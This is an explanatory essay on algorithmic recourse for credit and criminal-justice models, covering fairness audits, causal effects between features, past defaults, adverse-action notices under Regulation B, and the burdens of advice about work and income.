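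Two groups can have the same average cost but have to make different changes. With the weights from the advertising audit, one group might have to change religion and another might have to move to a different area and income bracket, each at a cost of 5. By this measure, the two groups would be equally well placed.

The method also does not ensure that the required changes make sense. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates people acting on recourse while the lender uses this training method. In one run, refused people initially had to increase one of their two features, but fifteen steps later they had to decrease both. If the features had been income and savings, people would have had to reduce both to get a loan.

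The comparison of men and women in the German credit data by Ustun and colleagues is more careful, because it matches people by repayment outcome and predicted risk. But their example of a matched pair shows how hard the remaining differences are to interpret. The woman wants to borrow $7,432 and the man $15,857, both over 36 months. The first option for each includes halving the loan, finding a guarantor and building up a checking account. She would also have to repay in 25 months and build up her savings account, while he would have to repay in 32 months, drop his co-applicant and get a job. Whether he has the harder task depends on how getting a job compares with building up savings, so this audit also has to judge how difficult each change is, even though it excludes the most personal ones.

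With those changes excluded, the audit still reflected how the model scores personal attributes. Being single adds 0.389 to an applicant's score, and each extra dollar borrowed subtracts 0.000077. Other things being equal, an applicant who isn't single must therefore borrow about $5,000 less to get the same score. The software never recommends divorce, but it records the larger loan reduction that this applicant needs. This works only when people have other ways to gain approval. In the advertising group, every action that would have changed the outcome involved becoming a parent, so excluding parenthood would leave no actions to compare.

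### Comparing people with their counterfactual twins

Distances can also misstate the effort people need, because they ignore how features affect one another. For this reason, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, measure cost with a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature influences the others. They propose two tests:

group gap = the difference between two groups' average costs of recourse
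individual gap = the largest difference between anyone's cost and that of their counterfactual twin.

The twin is an estimate of what a person's record would have been if they had belonged to another group, for instance if a woman had been a man. The model also has to estimate how her education, job and hours would have differed.

The individual test can detect unfairness that doesn't show up in group averages. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which half of each group has the feature needed for approval, so the average cost of recourse is the same for both groups. But in their causal model, changing a person's group would also reverse whether they have the feature, so every refused person would have been approved as a member of the other group.

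They prove that the individual gap is zero if the classifier uses only features that group membership does not influence, and if the available actions and their costs would be the same whichever group the person belonged to. Restricting a classifier to such features can make it much less accurate. On one artificial dataset, accuracy was 65.5 per cent with the restriction and 86.5 per cent without it. The second condition can fail if, for example, the law or social pressure keeps members of one group out of certain jobs.

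In a case study on the Adult census data, von Kügelgen and colleagues treated sex, age, nationality and marital status as non-actionable, and education, occupation, working hours and type of employer as actionable. They sampled ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of eight groups and compared each person with seven counterfactual twins. The classifier did not use sex, age or nationality, but they still found differences in recourse across all three.

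The largest individual gap in cost was 61.53, between an older woman from outside the United States and her twin, an older American man. The woman worked 25 hours a week without pay, and her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67.0. Her twin could reverse the prediction by going to professional school, at a cost of 5.5.

Most of this difference comes from the units. The cost of 67 is the number of extra weekly hours (92 − 25), so one more hour a week counts about as much as one more level of education. If the researchers had measured work in blocks of ten hours, the two costs would have been 6.7 and 5.5, a gap of only 1.2. The software recommended professional school for the American man and more than 13 hours of work every day for the woman, and that difference does not depend on the units.

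This approach lets an auditor reveal the effect of nationality by comparing people across nationalities, without advising anyone to change theirs. An auditor could treat religion the same way. Kavouras and colleagues object that causal comparisons of individuals are impractical because they need strong assumptions about how features influence one another. The objection is reasonable for the Adult study, where the twins' education and hours depend on a causal graph borrowed from earlier research. But it doesn't justify making religion actionable, since an auditor can also compare religious groups without a causal model, as Ustun and colleagues did with men and women.

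### Gaps that changing the model can't close

Some differences in recourse come from people's circumstances, even when a model is accurate and approves the same share of each group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe two groups whose incomes are centred on the pass mark for a credit card, so half of each group gets the card. Incomes vary twice as much in one group as in the other. Refused people fall short by an average of 0.80 units in the group with less variation and 1.60 in the group with more. To make recourse perfectly equal, the lender would have to approve everyone or no one.

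They suggest that a public body could close such a gap with subsidies. In one version, the body gives 1.5 to everyone in the more unequal group who is more than 1.5 below the pass mark. This reduces the average shortfall in that group to about 0.92 and the gap between the groups from 0.80 to 0.12.

The subsidy brings people closer to approval, but the researchers chose the amounts so that nobody would get a card as a result. It would also let some people overtake others. Someone 1.6 below the pass mark would end up 0.1 below it, while someone 1.4 below would receive nothing.

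The proposal is more promising for nationality than for religion. If immigrants have fewer routes to approval because they lack access to professional training, a public body could pay for that training without asking anyone to change nationality. But it should not pay people to convert or have children to get approved. If having a recorded religion improves a person's chance of approval, the organisation using the model should stop using religion as an input.

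### What an audit report should disclose

Kavouras and colleagues ask auditors to be open about their settings, and their appendix shows which details matter. Readers can redo the count for the advertising group because the paper lists every sufficient action. For the German credit audit, the paper gives the weights and running time but no actions or group results, so readers can't tell whether any finding relied on someone ceasing to be a foreign worker.

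| Information a reader needs | Why it matters | Advertising audit | German credit audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features can change, in which direction, and the reason for each choice | Separates impossible changes from improper ones | Some rules, few reasons | Some rules, few reasons |
| Weights, units and where they came from | Shows what the auditor treated as equally hard | Weights given, basis not explained | Weights given, basis not explained |
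| How the audit treats missing values | Separates a real change from a newly completed record | Yes | No |
| Every action counted, with its effectiveness for each group | Allows a recount | For three groups | No |
| Results with personal features fixed | Shows whether the verdict depends on them | No | No |

The researchers could easily have repeated both audits with religion, parenthood, age and foreign-worker status held fixed, since the advertising audit ran in about 14 minutes and the German one in less than 12.

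Lenders may resist publishing complete lists of actions. Ustun and colleagues note that model owners worry outsiders could use such information to reconstruct a model, and cite a public campaign to work out how the German credit score Schufa is calculated. They also suggest that regulators could make recourse audits compulsory. The regulator could then receive the full list in confidence and require the lender to publish the audit results both with and without the personal changes.

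## Past defaults, credit scores and convictions: records that change only indirectly

People can decide to pay off a card or change religion, but their credit score rises only when something else changes, such as the amount they owe. Past defaults and convictions are even harder to change because they have already happened, although a lender can stop counting an old default and a court can clear a conviction. A recourse table that marks each attribute as changeable or not, with a single Y or N, therefore describes these records poorly.

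### Features that change only through other features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish immutable features, such as race, from actionable ones, such as a bank balance. They class credit scores as mutable but not actionable. A person cannot change the score directly, but it may change when they change their salary or savings. This third category is needed only because features influence one another. If a feature could change only when someone acted on it directly, every feature that was not actionable would also be immutable.

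To represent these influences, Karimi and colleagues use a causal model with one equation for each feature. The equation gives the feature's value in terms of the features that influence it, plus a term for everything else about the person. An action is an intervention: it replaces the equation for one feature with a value the person has chosen, and the other equations then pass on the effects. Any feature *i* that the person does not act on becomes

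new *x*ᵢ = old *x*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(new values of its causes) − *f*ᵢ(old values of its causes).

The software may not act directly on a feature that is mutable but not actionable, but it may act on the feature's causes. It may not act on an immutable feature or its causes, so treating race as immutable also rules out acting on birthplace.

An invented lender shows the difference this makes. The lender computes

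total = credit score − 5 × debt − 10 × number of credit cards,

with debt in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone with 580 or more. An applicant has a credit score of 640, debts of $10,000 and four cards, so her total is 640 − 50 − 40 = 550. Suppose that her credit score rises by 5 points for every $1,000 she repays and falls by 8 for every card she closes, because closing a card leaves her with less unused credit.

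| Action | Total if the credit score stayed at 640 | New credit score | Actual total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay $3,000 | 565 | 655 | 580 | Approve |
| Repay $6,000 | 580 | 670 | 610 | Approve |
| Close three cards | 580 | 616 | 556 | Refuse |

Software that treats the features as independent would advise her to repay $6,000 or close three cards. She needs to repay only $3,000, and if she closed three cards she would be refused again. If the software also treated the credit score as actionable, it might tell her to raise it by 30 points, which is no help unless she knows how.

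Treating the score as immutable can also distort an audit. Suppose the applicant could afford to repay at most $4,000 and the action set did not let her close any cards. The auditor would calculate a best total of 570 and report that she had no recourse, although repaying $3,000 would be enough.

Karimi and colleagues give a similar example of an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Standard methods recommend saving another $5,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to meet the requirement (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). By the paper's cost function, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving $5,000 separately. That comparison is less convincing than the arithmetic, because the cost function only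 divides each change by the feature's range, and many people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise.

The model must also specify whether an action replaces a feature's usual causes or adds to them. Suppose the same applicant gets a $5,000 raise and $2,500 from her family. If she keeps saving 30 per cent of her salary, her balance rises by $4,000 and she reaches exactly the $225,000 needed for approval. If the software instead uses the gift to set her balance at $27,500, it omits the extra savings from her raise and wrongly predicts a refusal.

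Karimi and colleagues used the German credit data to compare advice that accounts for causal links with advice that ignores them, for 50 refused people. Advice that ignored the links required 39 per cent more effort on average with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. They estimated the causal equations from the same data, so the reduction in effort is real only if those equations are correct. One 32-year-old man could wait six years, or wait one year and borrow $800 less. In their causal model, the smaller loan also shortens his repayment period from 24 to 22 months. They treat that period as mutable but not actionable, whereas Ustun and colleagues let applicants change it directly.

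### When nobody knows the causes

Lenders rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this as their method's main limitation, and they add in their survey that observational data alone cannot identify the causal graph, the diagram of which features influence which. A lender's files might show that people with large debts tend to have low credit scores. Debt may lower scores, or low scores may lead to higher interest rates and so to more debt. Either would produce the same pattern, but they have different implications for someone deciding whether to repay a loan.

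Karimi and colleagues reply that anyone who recommends real actions faces the same problem. A method without a causal graph still relies on the causal assumption that features don't affect each other, or that people can change one feature and hold the others constant without effort. This assumption is often less plausible than a rough graph.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that advice based on a rough graph is safer. Suppose the invented applicant's credit score rises by only 2 points for each $1,000 repaid, instead of 5. If she follows the causal advice and repays $3,000, her total will be 646 − 35 − 40 = 571 and the lender will refuse her again. Advice to repay $6,000 would still work. Counting on helpful side effects reduces what people have to do but leaves less room for error. A lender unsure of its equations could count harmful side effects in full and helpful ones only in part.

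Ustun and colleagues recognise a related problem with their own lists of recommended changes. Someone who follows a list may still fail because they unknowingly alter a feature that isn't on it. The researchers suggest adding a safety margin or naming the features that must stay the same. For the invented applicant, the second option would mean telling her that closing three cards works only if her credit score doesn't fall, which is an accurate warning but not one she could comply with.

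Credit scores are an easier case than most because a credit bureau calculates them from a formula, while no comparable formula exists for the effect of a degree on someone's salary. Ustun and colleagues mention that bureaus already offer simulators that show consumers how an action would change their score. A lender could use such a tool to work out the effect of repaying a debt.

### "Ever defaulted" and "recently defaulted"

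No action today can undo a past default, which makes it different from a credit score. Whether the default blocks recourse depends on how the lender encodes it as a feature.

Ustun and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiment on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained nine models with increasingly strong penalties on the number of features, and the penalties had little effect on accuracy. With weak penalties, every refused customer had recourse, but stronger penalties removed features that people could change, leaving some customers no way to gain approval. By auditing the models with different action sets, the researchers traced the problem to a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan.

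They suggest replacing it with a feature for whether the customer has *recently* defaulted, which would let the model provide recourse. They do not report results for a retrained model, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Suppose a lender requires that a customer has not defaulted "recently", meaning within the past two years. A customer who defaulted 18 months ago will meet this condition in six months if they don't default again, and one who defaulted five years ago already meets it. If the condition were that a customer has not "ever" defaulted, neither could meet it. The customers' histories and the action set's treatment of time are the same under both conditions, so whether a feature is actionable depends partly on how it is defined.

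This form of recourse involves waiting, which the discussion of age gave reasons to exclude. Unlike someone waiting for a birthday, however, the customer must also avoid another default for the rest of the two years. That gives them some control, although less than they would have over a new application made today. The length of the period also matters, because a ten-year limit would still make the feature changeable but might be useless to someone who needs a loan this year.

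A lender may object that old defaults still help to predict repayment, but it could keep some of that information by using the number of years since each default and giving older defaults less weight. Ustun and colleagues also note that regulations in some industries already require organisations to disregard old records. Such a rule implies that holding a past event against someone indefinitely is unfair, even if the event remains informative.

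Some datasets record both whether an event ever happened and whether it happened recently. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use data on home equity loans, which are secured on the borrower's house. They hold constant whether an applicant has ever missed payments, but they allow "missed a payment within the past year" to change from yes to no. When it does, their software adds a year to the applicant's account history to reflect the time that has passed.

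Researchers have also treated the same history differently. Using the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues allowed counts of late payments to change, and one recommendation reduced the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero. Cheon and colleagues recoded late payments in that dataset as a yes-or-no history and made it non-actionable. Reducing the count to zero makes sense if it covers a limited period and the late payment will soon drop out, but a count that covers the person's whole life cannot go down.

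Calling "ever defaulted" immutable creates another problem in the causal account of Karimi and colleagues, because their rule would then treat the feature's causes as immutable too. Those causes could include debt and income, which a person can still change. It would be more accurate to say that the feature can change from no to yes but not back.

### Prior offences in COMPAS

Kavouras and colleagues used FACTS to compare recourse for white and African-American defendants in COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset named after a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They trained their own model on the data, so they did not audit the commercial tool.

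The audit grouped prior offences into five bands and gave any move between bands a cost of 1. Moving from the band for 10 to 15 offences to the lowest band therefore has the same cost as moving to the band for 1 to 5. The paper's text defines the lowest band as no offences, but the labels in the results would also include people with one. Changing age bracket has a cost of 10, so the audit treats erasing around a dozen offences as ten times easier.

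The gap in the number of effective actions was largest for defendants aged 25 to 45 with 10 to 15 prior offences, a misdemeanour charge and no juvenile misdemeanours. Moving to the lowest band reversed the prediction for all the white defendants and 83.33 per cent of the African-American defendants. At the 70 per cent threshold, white defendants had seven sufficient actions and African-American defendants had four.

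| Which actions count | White | African-American | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the published list | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| None that raise the charge to a felony | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| None that change prior offences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three extra actions for white defendants combine a shorter record with a more serious current charge. They work despite the felony charge, and no defendant would want that option, but they still count as additional opportunities under equal choice for recourse.

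The gap is also weak evidence of bias because the group is small. The published percentages fit a group of two white defendants and six African-American defendants. If so, one person accounts for the difference between 100 and 83.33 per cent. The researchers' statistical test could not detect bias in a group of that size, because the gap would have to exceed about 1.11 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the largest possible gap is 1.

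Another COMPAS group received an infinite score for bias against African-American defendants. These defendants had a misdemeanour charge and one juvenile offence in the category "other". Removing that offence reversed the prediction for 42.86 per cent of the white defendants, while no action reached the 30 per cent threshold for African-American defendants. The percentages fit 3 of 7 white defendants and 5 of 18 African-American defendants. One more reversed prediction among the 18 would have changed the verdict to fair.

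It is unclear what reducing a defendant's prior offences to none would involve. The defendant could not follow it as advice. A person whose file contains someone else's offences could have it corrected, but that would be contesting an error and would not apply to everyone in the group.

Kavouras and colleagues regard actions on whole groups as measures that an outside body could take, so the change could represent a law that clears old convictions. This reading is coherent, but the effort would then fall on the state, and a weight of 1 doesn't measure how hard it is to pass such a law. The new predictions might also be inaccurate, because the model learned about people with no recorded offences mainly from people who had never had a record cleared, and those with cleared records may reoffend at a different rate. A legislature might still want to clear the records because it thinks courts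 and employers should stop using them, however predictive they are.

The result is easiest to defend as a counterfactual explanation, meaning that the model would have made a different prediction about these defendants without their prior offences. This helps explain what drives the prediction, but it does not show that anyone has recourse.

### The duty to give reasons

US lenders must explain a refusal whether or not the applicant can do anything about the cause. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which requires a written notice that either gives specific reasons or tells applicants that they have a right to them. An applicant told only of that right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to provide them.

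The regulation requires the reasons to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (as reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff). A lender may not merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score. The invented lender could not tell the applicant only that her total was 550, but would have to identify what lowered it, such as her debts.

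This wording does not limit the duty to reasons that an applicant can act on. In an example from the CFPB, a lender tells a consumer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record. This counts as denying an application, so the lender must comply with the notice rules, even though the consumer cannot undo the bankruptcy.

The 2026 amendments to Regulation B do not appear to have changed this duty. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes to the effects test, the rule against discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the statement of reasons.

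The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notices, including for some insurance and employment decisions. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the two laws serve different purposes, and notices under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are partly meant to make lending decisions more transparent. Transparency can matter even to an applicant who cannot change the result.

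### How often do the stated reasons help?

Lenders often use software such as SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give in a notice. The software estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Cheon and colleagues investigated whether changing the features named by these methods would get an applicant approved. A feature can contribute heavily to a refusal even if no permitted change to it would reverse the decision.

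They propose selecting features by a responsiveness score instead:

*μ*ⱼ(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval | *a* ∈ *A*ⱼ(*x*) ),

where *A*ⱼ(*x*) contains the permitted actions on feature *j*, including any effects on other features. When there are finitely many actions, the score is the share of them that lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore has a score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it has a score of 1, and age has a score of 0 because it cannot change.

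The score measures what share of the allowed changes would work, not how hard they are to make, so it depends on the limits the designer sets. Suppose an applicant needs $2,000 more income a month. If the action set allows increases of up to $4,000, half of the allowed increases are enough and the score is 0.5. If it allows increases of up to $10,000, the score rises to 0.8, although the applicant is no more likely to get a raise.

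Cheon and colleagues tested the approach on three credit datasets with three types of model. For every refused person, they produced explanations naming up to four features, the number the CFPB recommends for notices. They also tried versions of SHAP and LIME that left out features nobody could change. The table gives the SHAP results for logistic regression. Its last column is calculated from the share of refused people who could gain approval by changing a single feature, because the others have no such feature for an explanation to name.

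| Dataset | Refused people with no recourse | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP named no feature that would work alone | Same, after leaving out non-actionable features | Lowest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2% | 41.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 27.6% |

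On the home equity data, much of the failure was unavoidable, because 59 per cent of refused people had no single change that would work. Among those who did, SHAP identified a helpful feature for only about 55 per cent. On the German credit data, nearly three-quarters of refused applicants could succeed by changing one feature, but SHAP identified such a feature for none of them. LIME did worse than SHAP on the home equity and Give Me Some Credit datasets, with failure rates of 92.7 and 65.5 per cent.

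Leaving out non-actionable features helped but did not solve the problem, because an applicant may be able to change a feature but not in a way that reverses the decision. By design, explanations based on responsiveness scores included only features that could reverse the decision when changed alone. People with no such features received no explanation.

The test is strict in that it counts an explanation as unhelpful if the features it names would have to be changed together. On the home equity data, 36.8 per cent of refused people needed to change at least two features, and a list of the right ones might have helped them.

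The figures for people with no recourse also depend on which actions are allowed. Cheon and colleagues describe their constraints as indisputable, but on the German data they do not let applicants ask for a smaller loan or a different repayment period, both of which Ustun and colleagues allowed. On the home equity data, they fix an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk and do not link it to any other feature. If that estimate improves when someone reduces their debts, it is mutable but not actionable, but the software treats it as immutable. In that case, some of the 22.2 per cent counted as having no recourse might have it.

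Even when a notice names a feature that could help, the applicant may not know which way or how far to change it. In a further experiment on Give Me Some Credit, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66 per cent but not at 55 per cent. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100 and, if nothing else changed, would be approved only if that income fell by at least $581. Fewer than 7 per cent of SHAP and LIME explanations named even one feature that could secure approval on its own, would keep doing so beyond some threshold and had to change in the direction people would expect.

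### Should a lender give reasons that an applicant cannot act on?

When no permitted change can reverse a person's refusal, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. They worry that people will mistake the reasons for a refusal for ways to reverse it. The SHAP explanation for one home equity applicant with no recourse listed the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of revolving credit in use. That person might spend months paying down card debt and still be refused.

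But notices have other purposes, as the same paper acknowledges. They can reveal that a lender relied on a protected attribute or on a mistake in someone's file. A person refused because of a default that never happened needs to know that the default was the reason. This information is more important because nobody can undo a real default, so an applicant who lacks it has neither recourse nor a basis for contesting the decision.

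Cheon and colleagues respond that regulators can address discrimination separately, through audits and less discriminatory models. Audits can find patterns across many applicants, but they will not tell a person that their file contains an error. One of the paper's own examples shows the risk of relying on audits. The most accurate model in that example refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Under the proposal, those applicants would receive no explanation, even though they were refused because of their age. US law does not allow a scoring system to count age against people of 62 and over.

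Withholding reasons would also be hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which makes no exception for people without recourse. A lender could not safely replace the principal reasons with the most responsive features either. For example, adding a guarantor might reverse a refusal that was mainly due to a past default, but the lack of a guarantor would not be the principal reason for that refusal. Replacing the reasons in this way could even hide a discriminatory one behind helpful advice.

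The better solution is to keep the reasons separate from the advice. A notice could state that a default in March 2025 was the main reason for the refusal and that nothing the applicant can change today would reverse the decision. If the lender counts defaults for two years, the notice could add that this one will stop counting in March 2027, provided the applicant does not default again. An applicant who never defaulted would know what to dispute, and one who did would know not to spend the months until then trying to change something else to get this loan.

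## Longer hours, more schooling, a new occupation: permitted advice and its burdens

Designers who rule out advice to marry or convert usually allow advice to work longer hours, study or change occupation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treated all three as actionable, and Kavouras and colleagues, in their audit, counted becoming a manager as a remedy for saleswomen in their forties. A lender has good reason to discuss work and income with an applicant, and many people can change both. But advice that is a minor inconvenience for one person can be impossible for another to follow.

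Suppose a lender refuses three sales assistants with identical records. Each earns $25 an hour, works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, and has been in the job for three years. The lender adds income in thousands of dollars to four points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone who scores 80 or more. All three score 50 + 12 = 62. The lender's software advises each of them to raise their income by $18,000 by working overtime and becoming a manager. One is a single mother of a four-year-old, one is a disabled man whose illness makes it dangerous to work more than 40 hours a week, and one is a woman with neither constraint.

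### From a feature to something a person can do

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies assumptions that must hold for advice like this to help. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an obvious action. But "increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, finding a new job or working more hours, and each affects other features differently.

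They illustrate the problem with a lender that, like the one in this example, considers income and length of employment. If the third applicant finds a manager's job elsewhere that pays $70,000 with overtime, her income rises by more than the recommended amount, but her years in the job fall to zero. She scores 70 and the lender refuses her again. If she stays where she is and her employer promotes her after a year, she needs only $14,000 more, because 64 + 16 = 80. None of the three can become a manager just by deciding to, because an employer must have a vacancy and choose them for it. The mother may lose out to colleagues who can stay late.

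Another assumption is that the data alone can show how big one change is compared with another. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's records might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of annual income, while a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale would reflect the applicant's circumstances. In the example, ten hours of overtime a week would add $12,500 a year to each person's recorded income, so the software would treat it as the same effort for all three.

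| Applicant | Added to recorded income | What ten more hours a week would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother | $12,500 | 12 hours of childcare a week at $18 an hour, which costs $10,800 a year and leaves $1,700 before tax |
| Disabled worker | $12,500, for as long as he can keep it up | A risk to his health, and so to the job he already has |
| Applicant with neither constraint | $12,500 | Ten hours less free time |

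The lender would also overestimate how much the mother's finances had improved. Her record would show a large raise, but she would have only about $140 more a month to repay the loan.

Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. They describe someone who is considering a new job because it offers better health insurance. A lender that rewards length of employment may advise this person to stay in their current job, which would help with the loan but mean forgoing the better insurance. The disabled worker could instead lose out by changing jobs, if a manager's salary took him over the income limit for a benefit he relies on. Side effects can be good too. A higher income helps with rent and much else, so a person might sensibly choose it over a change that the software rates as easier.

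The last assumption is that the model stays the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are approval and denial. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have stayed for five or more, so the score of someone who waited too long for a promotion would fall. Lenders also charge different interest rates, so advice on qualifying for an expensive loan may be useless to someone who would accept only a cheap one.

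### An experiment on circumstances the model doesn't know

Specific advice can lead people to overlook better options. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, give the example of a refused applicant who can't work extra shifts because of childcare. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant may never learn that using less of their credit limit would also work.

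The researchers tested this with participants recruited online, who acted as career counsellors for fictional students. A model had rejected each student for an internship based on four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. The counsellors chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying, and each course added one star. They also knew that the students were short of money and needed to reapply as soon as possible, information the model did not have. Following the advice exactly took two semesters in some cases and three in others, although in the three-semester cases a different set of courses would have worked in two.

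Some refusal letters named the exact improvements that would reverse the decision, while others gave only reason codes, a list of the skills that had counted most. Students got the internship about equally often with either kind of letter. But when the course schedule made the specific advice slow to follow, counsellors who received it chose plans that took longer. In a later experiment, letters with two specific alternatives led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the course schedule didn't suit the advice. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least.

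The counsellors had a complete timetable of courses and earned at most ten cents extra per student. Real applicants have no timetable of future promotions and childcare places, so a list of reasons alone might help them less than it helped the counsellors. The results still support giving applicants the main reasons along with several options, so that someone who can't follow the first suggestion knows what else to try.

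### Better advice requires private information

The lender would have to know about the mother's child, working pattern and childcare options to choose advice that suits her. Barocas and colleagues mention illness, a new baby, an ageing relative and plans to return to education as facts that affect whether someone will look for a new job. They call this an autonomy paradox. Lenders explain decisions to give people more control over their lives, but to make the explanations useful they must intrude on people's privacy, which is part of that control.

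The paper draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. The mother may tell friends online that she is struggling to find a childminder. If lenders read such posts to improve their advice, she has a reason to stop confiding in her friends.

People sometimes gain control by giving up information, as when they hire a lawyer. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, whereas a lender could use what it learns to steer an applicant towards the interest rate most profitable for itself. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions. Such a duty would discourage self-serving advice, but a well-meaning lender would still need to find out what the mother can manage.

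### Asking people what they prefer

The obvious way to find out is to ask. Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed a method that shows a person pairs of possible changes and asks which they would rather make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, explain how it turns the answers into personal costs. Each feature *i* receives a number *β*ᵢ such that

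Pr(person would rather change *i* than *j*) = exp(*β*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ)].

The method uses −*β*ᵢ as the weight on feature *i*, so features that people are reluctant to change get higher weights. If the mother chooses borrowing less over working overtime in three out of four comparisons, the two weights differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Her answers determine only the differences between weights, so someone still has to decide where the scale starts. Weights of 0 for borrowing less and 1.1 for overtime fit her answers as well as weights of 1 and 2.1 do. But the two pairs can lead to different advice, because the first treats giving up any amount of the loan as no burden and the second counts it as one.

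Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on people after a pilot that showed why personal weights might be necessary. In the pilot, 20 online workers each compared pairs of options for 20 refused loan applicants. In each pair, one option required less total change on a standard measure, and the other was easier according to weights the researchers had chosen. Participants picked the option the researchers had weighted as easier only 36 per cent of the time. One said they would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less. Two others put the loan amount at one end of their rankings, but one put education at the opposite end and the other put credit score there.

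For the main study, the researchers interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. They learned each person's weights from 25 comparisons in the first interview. In the second, they offered 15 choices between an option that suited those weights and one that involved less total change. On average, participants chose the personalised option 80.2 per cent of the time.

The researchers also looked for limits by gradually increasing a proposed change until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One person said that a raise of more than 20 per cent would require a new job. The researchers classified both options as acceptable in only 32 of 369 such scenarios. In the other 337, a personal limit ruled out at least one option, so knowing people's limits may matter more than knowing their preferences. When both options were acceptable, the personal weights correctly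 predicted 27 of the 32 choices. The researchers acknowledge that this figure may be too high, because they developed their prediction model from the same data.

In a larger study, people were most willing to act on the recommendations that involved the least change, but beyond that minimum, the amount of change made no difference. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 people who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their own details, imagined applying to borrow a third of their annual income, and were refused and given recommendations drawn from the profiles of people who earned enough to qualify. These could include a more senior position, different working hours, side jobs or a further degree.

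Tominaga and colleagues ruled out only changes that were impossible or extremely rare, so an ordinary employee's position could, in principle, rise as far as president. The hidden approval rule depended only on income relative to the loan, so a promotion without enough extra pay would not have secured approval. The study measured how people react to advice about work, and did not test whether they could follow it or whether it would succeed.

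Participants in both studies responded to imagined refusals, and none had to work the overtime they accepted. Other evidence is thinner. The pilot in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) compared software that learns from users' choices with software that only applies the limits they set, but its 12 participants were too few to settle which works better. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recourse methods depend on a cost function, but that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions from a human perspective before.

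### Separating "I can't" from "I'd rather not"

The individualised approach of Budde and colleagues, in which people describe their circumstances before the software recommends anything, distinguishes two kinds of answer. A hard constraint removes a feature from that person's action set. A soft constraint leaves it in but makes it more expensive, through a personal cost function:

personal cost = sum of *w*ᵢ × (cost of changing feature *i*), over the features this person can change,

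where *w*ᵢ rises with the difficulty the person reports. People could sort features into possible and impossible, rank the possible ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score.

The disabled worker needs a hard constraint on his hours. If he could only rank overtime as his least preferred change, the software might still recommend it, just as it can recommend marriage under any finite penalty. The table shows how often this happened when Budde and colleagues gave simulated loan applicants random rankings of four features. They compared an exhaustive search with a much faster neural network. A profile counts as realistic if it is at least as likely, given the data, as the person's current one.

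| Method | Rankings | Recommendation works | Includes a least-wanted change | Resulting profile is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Ignored | 95.9% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Exhaustive search | Used | 95.9% | 44.3% | 100% |
| Neural network | Ignored | 99.9% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Neural network | Used | 99.6% | 2.9% | 53.2% |

The network almost stopped recommending the changes people least wanted, but nearly half of its recommendations then led to unrealistic profiles. The search, which accepted only realistic profiles, still recommended one of those changes to 44 per cent of people.

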